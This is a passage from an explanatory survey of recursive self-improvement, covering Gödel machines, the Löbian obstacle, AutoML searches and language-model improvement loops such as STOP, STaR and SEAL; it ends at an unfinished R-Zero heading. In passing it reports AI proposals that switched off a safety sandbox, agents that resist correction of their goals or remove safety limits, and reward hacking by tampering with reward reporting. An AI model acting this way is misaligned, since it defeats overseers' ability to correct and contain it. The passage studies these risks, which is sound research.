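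While the present software keeps running, it also keeps searching for a better replacement, so a proof of the target theorem also shows that waiting for another candidate would not be better. Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", in contrast to a greedy search that accepts the first improvement and may miss a larger one. The term assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it compares the switch only with what the existing searcher would go on to do. A much better program may exist that the searcher would take too long to find.

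The same comparison covers changes that make the machine better at improving itself. If the replacement includes a faster proof searcher, the expected rewards from its later discoveries count in favour of switching. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate procedure for improving its improver, because one proof covers all the later changes that the switch makes possible.

### A rewrite the machine can prove

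Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. Suppose the machine will run for 1,000,000 steps and, under the axioms, each press takes one step and earns one point, the most any step can earn. The original solver earns nothing during a set-up phase that lasts until step 400,000. The searcher generates a replacement that would take over at step 10,000, spend 100 steps rewriting the software and then press the lever until the end, earning 989,900 points.

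The machine also needs an upper bound on what it could earn by waiting in order to prove the target theorem. Suppose the axioms imply that no other candidate can take control for at least 500 steps. Even a perfect program that took over after 500 steps would earn at most 989,500 points, and keeping the original solver would earn 600,000. The proof needs only this arithmetic and a few facts about the code.

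Improvements to the searcher can be just as easy to justify. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or not making it.

### Why useful rewrites can lack a proof

Suppose the axioms no longer guarantee that the lever will keep giving rewards. The solver tried it 1,000 times before starting its set-up phase and got a reward every time. An engineer would switch to pressing it. The machine can turn its observations into theorems, but they concern only the past. If the axioms allow the lever to stop working and don't give a probability for this, the machine cannot prove that pressing it has the higher expected reward.

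Schmidhuber's remedy is to add axioms that assign probabilities to the possible environments, so that the machine can prove statements about expected reward under those probabilities. But if the axioms assign too low a probability to a harmful environment, the machine can correctly prove the target theorem and still make itself worse.

Incompleteness is a separate problem that better knowledge of the environment would not solve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, including that the system is consistent. Suppose a Gödel machine with no fixed lifespan spends half its time looking for a contradiction in its own axioms, because finding one would earn a huge reward. Anyone who trusts the axioms would delete this routine. To delete it for the same reason, the machine would have to prove that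 its axioms contain no contradiction, which it cannot do if they are consistent.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore changes it cannot prove beneficial, even with unlimited computing power. He adds that many theorems about undecidable problems concern infinite sets of cases, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a finite lifetime. The machine could settle some of these questions by checking every case, but it might not have time.

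Even when a proof exists, finding it can take more computation than the improvement justifies. The initial searcher uses a form of Levin search on "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. If the programming language has 10 equally likely instructions, a specific technique 12 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻¹². If that technique takes 1,000 steps to run, the searcher may need roughly 10¹⁵ steps to finish running it, or about 12 days at a billion steps a second. For a technique 20 instructions long, the same calculation gives about three million years.

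Computer scientists often leave overhead like this out of their analysis because it is a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could remove such constants by rewriting its own searcher. However, it must find the first useful rewrite with the original searcher, so the largest overhead may come before any gain. He suggests adding useful theorems as axioms at the start but doesn't specify which ones. Better theorem provers could greatly reduce the computation needed for the search, but they would not supply missing facts about the environment.

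### The Löbian obstacle

The lever program is easy to trust because it never proves anything. In recursive self-improvement, the successor must approve further changes, and a successor that relies on proofs to do so, as the original program does, is much harder to justify.

A person who trusts the machine's proof system, *T*, can argue that the successor's actions will be good because it will act only on what *T* proves, and whatever *T* proves is true. The machine has to make this argument inside *T*, so *T* must prove, for each relevant statement φ, "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true".

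If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, this becomes "*T* does not prove 0 = 1", which means that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the problem to every other statement by showing that *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The machine therefore cannot give its successor general permission to act on future proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

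*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows what can go wrong if designers add the missing trust as an axiom. Its example is an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. The agent can press the button now or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later still. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that waiting is fine, and it reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. The paper calls this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory without the extra axiom cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

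A Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor that uses the same proof system is consistent. It also has trouble evaluating the option of not switching, because its current software would keep acting on proofs from that same system. If the system were inconsistent, a later search could "prove" anything and might happen to choose the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out, so it may be unable to prove that switching now is strictly better.

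The lever example avoids both problems, because the successor uses no proofs and even the best possible later program would earn fewer points. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also still holds, since it covers only what follows once the machine has a proof. The obstacle makes such proofs hard to find for switches to a better improver, and those switches matter most for recursion.

### Partial remedies

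Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. One of their remedies uses a series of proof systems. *T*₀ is standard set theory, *T*₁ adds axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ does the same for *T*₁, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆. But each successor's system is weaker than its predecessor's, so after seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite this way.

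Benja Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound systems in which each can prove the next one reliable for certain claims, so the agent never runs out of systems. These are claims that something holds at every future step, where a computer can check each step. They include "The AI does not destroy the world before step *n*", for every *n*, if the environment is computable, but not "The agent will eventually press the button". Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of total rewards in the required form, provided later rewards count for less and the relevant quantities are computable, but they describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

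Agents that reason with probabilities may not need certainty about their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, and they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. But Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

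### What happens to the machine's goals

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present one. Schmidhuber argues that this requirement stops the machine from switching to a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. If the present goal is to win chess games, a new goal that gives full marks for losing would lead to fewer wins, so the machine would not adopt it.

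Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. They analyze three idealized agents that can change their own goals or policies at any time:

| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Effect of self-modification it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have later | A change in how it scores outcomes | Adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
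| Ignorant | Its current goals | No change in its later actions | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goals | A change in its later actions | Makes only changes that are harmless by its current goals |

Let *h*ₖ be the history up to step *k*, *u*ₖ the agent's utility function at step *k*, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At step *t*, the hedonistic agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ*u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ), so it can raise its score by changing *u*. The realistic agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ*u*ₜ(*h*ₖ), which scores every future step with its current utility function. It also takes into account that if it changes its utility function, its future self will act on the new one.

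Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modified itself only when it expected a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that their agent is safe even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

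A Gödel machine has the two properties of the realistic agent, because its target theorem uses the present utility function and compares what the old and new software would do. But it doesn't have to be optimal at the start. It keeps its existing behaviour until it proves that something else is better, so it can pursue its goal badly even if the goal never changes.

Keeping the original goal is also undesirable if the designers got it wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its utility function. An agent meant to develop its goals as it learns may rewrite itself to stop learning them. The result also doesn't rule out every kind of reward hacking. The chess agent would not replace its utility function, but it might alter the program that reports the state of the board to always show a win. A Gödel machine whose utility is the sum of its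 reward signals has the same weakness.

Other safety constraints have even less protection because the design protects only the goal its designers wrote down. The machine can remove a limit in the original code if it proves that doing so would raise utility. Such a proof could succeed if the utility function gives no value to what the limit protects.

### What researchers built

Schmidhuber's paper contains theorems and examples but no experiments. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addressed how to build a Gödel machine. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said that building an actual Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was collaborating on it with MIRI, the Californian organization where Fallenstein and Soares worked. There seems to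 be no published report since then of a complete Gödel machine that proved a general rewrite of itself useful and then carried it out.

The Gödel machine therefore has no measured product gain or improver gain to compare with those of the success-story learners. The later Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own source code, is named after the Gödel machine but uses testing instead of proof.

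## AutoML: searching for architectures, optimizers and learning algorithms

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, selects designs by their test scores, without the proof a Gödel machine needs before it changes its code. An outer search proposes a design, such as the layout of a neural network or a rule for training one. An inner run trains a model using that design and measures its performance. The outer search uses the scores to choose its next proposals, so it is the improver, and the inner run is part of the evaluator. Scoring one proposal can take hours, and a search may need thousands of proposals.

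### One cycle of neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, the outer search designs networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small neural network, the controller, to design classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. One cycle had four steps:

1. The controller wrote a design as a sequence of choices. For each layer it picked the size and number of the filters that scan the image, and which earlier layers to connect to.
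2. The system built this "child" network and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. It measured the child's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward was the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed, which widens the gap between good networks. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95, for example, give rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.
4. It compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If the reward was higher, the controller became more likely to repeat those choices.

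The search trained 12,800 child networks, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, which is roughly 400,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours.

The network the controller designed misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le reduced the error rate to 3.65%, their best result, by adding 40 filters to every layer. A similar human design had an error rate of 3.74%, and the best human design had one of 3.46%.

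### Weight sharing and the random-search test

Most of the compute went into training each candidate network from scratch, after which its weights were discarded. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by treating every candidate as part of one large network. Each operation in the large network has its own weights, and every candidate that includes the operation shares them. The system, ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller with those weights fixed.

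ENAS took less than 16 hours on one GPU and found a network with an error rate of 2.89%. A 2018 version of Zoph and Le's method had reached 2.65%, but it used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or at least 32,400 GPU-hours. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no candidate can reach its best performance with shared weights, because they must also suit all the others. The search may therefore rank candidates wrongly.

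Weight sharing cut the compute needed for the search by a factor of more than 1,000, but the controller's contribution was less clear. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked networks at random and stopped training the weak ones early. Their best network had an error rate of 2.85%, slightly better than the ENAS result. On a language benchmark, random search scored a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 for ENAS (lower is better). Combining random choice with weight sharing gave the best result of any architecture search on that benchmark.

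Zoph and Le found that their controller beat random search, and DARTS, a leading method in 2019, still beat Li and Talwalkar's simpler baseline. So learned search helped, but less than earlier comparisons suggested, because many of them gave random search only a few tries or trained every random candidate in full. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture-search papers from major conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most of the papers reported only the best network, presumably from a single search.

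Random search did well partly because people had built the search spaces from layers that experts had already refined, which meant that many combinations worked. AM had benefited in the same way from the fit between Lisp and mathematics.

### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this help. Its search started from empty programs and could use 65 mathematical operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school, with no ready-made layers or derivatives. Each program had three parts: one set up the memory, one made predictions, and one adjusted the memory using the right answer. The search repeatedly picked a few programs at random from a population, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

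Random search could not make enough progress because good programs were rare, as few as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. Real and colleagues used very small tasks so that each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A typical experiment ran for five days on 100 to 1,000 cores, enough time to test about 90 billion to 4 trillion programs.

AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error. It then found algorithms that beat such a network on small image tasks, using techniques researchers already knew, such as averaging a model's weights over time. The advantage carried over to other image collections. Real and colleagues cite Lenat and Schmidhuber as forerunners but say they "have dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". AutoML-Zero could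 rewrite every part of a learning algorithm but not its own evolutionary search.

### Lion: an optimizer short enough to read

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, aimed a similar search at larger models. They evolved only the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and started from AdamW, a standard hand-designed one. The result was Lion, which updates each weight *w* as follows:

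*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with that weight, and *m* is a running average of past gradients. The step size is η, and λ controls how strongly the weight is pulled toward zero. AdamW scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it stores a second running average for every weight. Lion uses only the sign, so it doesn't need the second average and takes less memory. Apart from the pull toward zero, it moves every weight by the same amount in each step.

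The search used the equivalent of about 3,000 days of computation on one TPU, Google's AI chip. To limit the computation needed, the team scored candidates on tasks that took under 20 minutes, although the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Candidates often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, and in half of 50 runs this started early. The team therefore chose the final program using a series of larger tasks, then simplified it.

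Lion cut the compute for pretraining image classifiers by a factor of up to 5, and for training image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. It had no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large language and image-text datasets, and its advantage shrank with small training batches. Google uses Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

Later work partly supports Lion's design. The review *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt sign function can stop some models from converging, and describes a variant with a smoother function. A separate evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced an optimizer with sign-based updates, but it kept some of the adaptive scaling that Lion dropped. This search and the one that found Lion both changed programs at random, while newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve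 use a language model to propose the changes.

### VeLO: an optimizer that is a neural network

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the optimizer's update formula with a neural network. Ordinary gradient descent updates a weight by *w* ← *w* − α*g*, where *g* is the gradient and people choose the step size α. VeLO uses *w* ← *w* − *U*(*g*, …; φ), where *U* is a network with its own weights φ. Its inputs include the gradient, the current loss (the model's error) and the fraction of training completed. The outer search adjusts φ so that models finish training with a low loss. This search ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

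On all 83 small test tasks, VeLO without any tuning beat Adam (a close relative of AdamW) with a tuned step size. It was more than four times faster on about half of them. But it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, on runs longer than 200,000 steps, and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

Because the outer search scored only the final loss, the loss under VeLO sometimes levelled off or even rose partway through training, then fell sharply just before the end. Users have to specify the length of training in advance, and VeLO does poorly if training continues past that point.

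In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five standard optimizers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam. The training length given to VeLO also needed tuning. A shorter length let it reach the target on one task but made it miss the target on another. Rezk and colleagues found no general speed advantage and suggest that the original tests included too few competitors and relied on tasks too similar to those used to train VeLO.

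### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes an outer loop that searches for the rule by which reinforcement-learning agents learn. A population of agents shares one network, which determines how each agent updates its behaviour and its predictions. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can discover what is worth predicting. The outer loop estimates how changes to the shared network would affect the agents' performance and adjusts the network to improve it.

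The team trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on a wider range of environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) gives Disco103's compute budget as 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The discovered rules matched or beat leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks and worked well in games that the search had not used.

Two later studies tested the rule in new settings. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for training groups of agents. On a flocking task, tuning two settings raised MAPPO's score by 0.062 but Disco103's by only 0.001, so Disco103 worked about as well without tuning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the Disco rule with and without its auxiliary part on a simple game. The full rule did far better on a 16-by-16 grid.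 On an 8-by-8 grid, the reduced version adapted faster when the rewards moved, though it finished slightly behind.

### Learned optimizers that trained one another

An optimizer like VeLO is a neural network, so in principle it can train its successor. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) tried this with an earlier design in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. They trained a learned optimizer with Adam, then used it to train new ones from scratch. The learned optimizer did about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, but the new optimizers got worse if training continued.

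In that experiment, a hand-designed optimizer had still trained the first learned one. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed it altogether:

1. They started with 10 learned optimizers whose weights were random, so none of them could yet train anything well.
2. Optimizers picked at random from this population trained the others.
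3. About every three hours, the system compared two members on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it.
4. Half the time, the system then picked a new trainer at random from the population.

The experiment ran for 10 days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or up to 120 million core-hours. At first the optimizers learned slowly or failed completely. After several days they matched Adam when Adam used one step size for all tasks. As the optimizers improved, they also became better trainers, so progress sped up. By the end, the population beat Adam even when Adam's step size was tuned for each task.

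This is the clearest case in AutoML of improvements feeding back into the improver. However, the optimizers started out almost useless, so much of the acceleration came from catching up with what people had already designed. People also wrote the selection procedure, which would have helped the population even without better trainers. Metz and colleagues ran no swap test and did not repeat the experiment using Adam as the trainer with the same budget. They did compare the optimizers with Adam, but only on the kinds of tasks used in training.

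The gains did not carry over to VeLO, the group's next and much larger system. An appendix to the VeLO paper describes using VeLO to train a new copy of its own design on about 4,000 machines. Training quickly became unstable and failed, even though VeLO's own training had included some tasks in which it trained other learned optimizers. VeLO could train the simpler 2020 design and kept improving it, but the group could not study this carefully because of the cost. The group concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", mainly because training an optimizer is so unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from.

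### Why one discovery rarely helped the next search

Most AutoML discoveries could not take over the job of the systems that found them. Zoph and Le's controller got better at proposing networks during its search, but the formula for training it was fixed, and the networks it designed could only classify images. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, see the same limit in many recent AI agents, which make their products more efficient while the research process "remains fixed".

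A discovery can still reduce the compute needed for the inner training runs. If Lion trained each candidate network in half the time, an architecture search could test twice as many candidates with the same compute. But this speedup happens only once, and doubling the number again would require an optimizer twice as fast as Lion. A search for optimizers would not get this speedup, because it has to test each candidate optimizer by training a model with it. The search could start from Lion instead of AdamW, but improvements on Lion are probably harder to find.

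The large savings in search compute came from methods that people designed, including weight sharing. Engineers sped up AutoML-Zero about fourfold by detecting programs that did the same thing, and another fivefold by dropping weak candidates early. A similar check for duplicates cut the compute used by the Lion search about tenfold.

The remaining benefit is reuse, since one search can pay for itself if many people use what it finds. If a search costs *C* and its discovery saves a fraction *s* of later computing costs, it breaks even once users have done work that would otherwise have cost *C*/*s*. The table applies this to several possible savings:

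| Discovery | Search cost | Assumed saving | Work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's image network | 400,000 GPU-hours | 5% | 8 million GPU-hours |
| Lion | 3,000 TPU-days | 50% | 6,000 TPU-days |
| Lion | 3,000 TPU-days | 10% | 30,000 TPU-days |
| VeLO | 120,000 TPU-days | 75% | 160,000 TPU-days |
| VeLO | 120,000 TPU-days | None | Never |

The 5% figure comes from Zoph and Le's report that their network ran 1.05 times as fast as the similar human design. Lion could plausibly save as much compute as its search used within a few large projects, because a single training run of the size its designers had in mind takes days on 512 newer TPUs. Whether VeLO can also make up for the compute used to develop it depends on which tests resemble real use. A fourfold speed-up would save 75%, and users would also save the compute needed for tuning, but Rezk and colleagues found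 no reliable saving on larger tasks.

A developer with few chips can use Lion to get better software for the same hardware without running the search, but only because Google had already used the compute needed to find it.

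## The first language-model loops: improving scaffolds, prompts and training data

Eurisko and many AutoML searches relied on small random changes, so people had to design languages and search spaces in which such changes would often be useful. A pretrained language model can read a program and a description of its goal, then write a revised version that is likely to run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this greatly narrows the search compared with earlier systems, which had to look through low-level code or raw network weights.

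Researchers could therefore use an existing model as the improver instead of building their own. Lenat had to enter Eurisko's knowledge of each field by hand, while GPT-4 could already write code and describe many search methods. The costs reported for the loops below exclude the compute used to pretrain the models.

Some of these loops rewrote the scaffold and left the base model unchanged, while others trained the model further on data it had written. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo, and changes to the model's weights as slower but more stable.

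### STOP: an improver applied to its own code

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the program that called it. This program, called an improver, takes a scoring function, a starting solution and a language model, and returns a new solution that should score higher. The researchers wrote a short seed improver, which asks the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score.

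An improver is also a program, so it can serve as the solution to be improved. It then needs a score of its own, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. This is the average score of the solutions the improver produces on *n* tasks:

û(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Each improver produces the next by working on its own code: *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*). The first round works as follows:

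1. The seed improver sends GPT-4 its own code and a description of the meta-utility, and asks for better versions.
2. STOP runs each candidate improver on the training tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it produces.
3. The candidate with the highest average becomes the new improver and starts the next round on its own code.

Step 2 uses most of the compute. The published code allows 25 evaluations of candidate improvers, each on five tasks with up to 25 model responses per task, for a maximum of 3,125 responses. In practice, a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls.

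The main task was learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program must label 20 new strings, and guessing would get about half of them right.

With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61% on problems not used in the loop. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse. Code produced by asking GPT-4 for one improvement scored 57.7%, counting only code that ran without errors. A hand-written improver that kept revising its best solution until it ran out of calls scored 64.2%.

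GPT-4 saw only placeholders for the task when it revised the improver, so it could not add tricks that work only for parity. Zelikman and colleagues took one successful improver after four rounds and tried it on five new tasks:

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
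| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This comes close to a swap test. Both improvers started from the same solutions under the same limits on model calls, and the later one did better on every task. But the seed has the model generate only one batch of solutions, while the later improver has it generate three, at different settings for how varied the output should be. Some of the gain may come from using more of the allowed model calls. The comparison also measures only how well each improver handles ordinary tasks. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at those without getting better at rewriting itself, and they report no test in which the seed and a later improver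 each wrote a successor.

Many of GPT-4's proposals were standard search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and tries to improve each. Another was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. Some proposals resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Zelikman and colleagues did not think the results were better than scaffolds written by experts. A small fraction of the proposals switched off a safety sandbox.

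The loop failed with weaker models. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, higher than GPT-4, but its average score fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs improved by at least 3%. One of its proposals was to replace strings at random, which did little damage to a short task program but broke the longer improver. When most proposals were harmful, the loop could select an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended progress. Mixtral, an open-weight model, declined more slowly because many of its changes, such as better documentation, were harmless.

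In 2023, a well-designed loop could not make up for a weak base model, and Zelikman and colleagues doubted that STOP would work consistently with any open model of the time. Later loops have produced clearer gains in the improver itself, including the one in the MetaRSI swap test described earlier. But in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still find such gains only in limited settings.

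### How much of the improver could change

*Promptbreeder* (2023) lets part of the improver change by evolving two kinds of prompt together. Task-prompts tell a language model how to solve a problem, and mutation-prompts tell it how to rewrite a task-prompt. The system also rewrites the mutation-prompts, for example by asking the model to "summarize and improve" one. It then uses the new mutation-prompt to write a task-prompt, which it tests. A single test is weak evidence about a mutation-prompt, because a bad one can produce a good task-prompt by chance. The procedure for rewriting mutation-prompts and selecting the winners stays fixed.

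Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a 2024 project by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, searched for whole agents written in code. A "meta agent" wrote new agents, tested them and added them to an archive that it used for later designs. The meta agent's own code never changed, so it could learn only from the examples in the archive.

Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced the same year, could rewrite its own code while running, including the code that decided what to change next. Despite its name, it relied on feedback from tasks and did not have to prove that a change would help. The higher task scores its developers reported are evidence only that it got better at the tasks, not that it got better at improving itself.

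### STaR: training on reasoning that reached the right answer

None of these scaffold loops changed the base model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had already built a loop that did. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each round had three steps:

1. The current model wrote reasoning and an answer for each training question.
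2. The system kept only the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer.
3. It trained a fresh copy of the original model on that reasoning and used this copy in the next round.

A better model solves more questions, which gives the next round more training data. But the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so the loop stalls when it can't solve any new ones. To delay this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the hint before training, so the examples read as if the model had found the answer unaided.

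At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, while a version trained on 10,000 examples that contained no reasoning scored 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5% with STaR and 60.0% when trained directly on the answers. A trained model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

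On that benchmark, better training data replaced a much larger model. But the loop needed 9,741 training questions that people had already answered, and the filter checked only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so random guessing would be right a fifth of the time, and the system would then train on whatever faulty reasoning came with the guess.

### Models that judged their own answers

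Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained it on 3,200 instructions with human answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers then trained it to write answers more like the highest-scoring one and less like the lowest-scoring one.

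The team tested three models, of which only the last two had trained on their own judgments:

| Rounds of self-training | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The loop slightly improved the judge's agreement with fixed human rankings, even though it added no new examples of judging. The human-checked judging examples had a much larger effect, since without them agreement was only 65.1%.

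The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the answers, and AI judges tend to prefer longer ones. The average answer more than doubled in length. However, the researchers' own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts also favoured the later models. The model improved little at mathematics and logic, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the loop mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off and did not test whether self-training affected the model's refusals of harmful requests.

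*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep the judge improving by having the model also grade its own judgments. The judge's agreement with people rose from 57.7% in the first round to 66.6% in the second, then fell to 63.4% and 63.0% in the next two. An ordinary self-rewarding loop, run for comparison, also peaked in the second round. This makes it doubtful that the steady rise Yuan and colleagues saw would have lasted much longer.

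The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a judge that stops improving limits feedback quality and leads to reward hacking. A model that judges itself also tends to approve its own mistakes. In the earlier experiment, the judge passed more and more answers while their true accuracy stayed at 20%.

### SEAL: learning to write useful training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, argue that a loop in which a model rewards itself is limited by the model's own judgment. Their system, SEAL, bases the reward on questions with known answers. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of facts that follow from the passage. SEAL trains the model on this list, then tests it on questions about the passage without access to the text. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones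 that led to the best scores.

After two rounds with 50 passages each, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. Lists from the untrained model already gave 39.7%, which accounts for nearly half of that gain. The other 7.3 points came from learning to write better lists. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%, slightly less than SEAL's.

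The 7.3 points are good evidence of an improver gain, though the comparison wasn't quite a swap test. The same model wrote the lists and learned from them, so the extra training may also have made it better at learning from them. The advantage over the untrained model's lists fell to 2.8 points when the model learned 200 passages at once.

Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on one effective style, breaking each passage into simple facts. When they applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a model. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage therefore takes two to three hours if the evaluations run one at a time.

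The team also let a model with 1 billion weights choose its own training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but on only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

SEAL could change only part of its improver. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that updates the system. In SEAL, people fixed both the template for self-edits and the method for turning them into new weights.

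### R-Zero: three good rounds, then a fall

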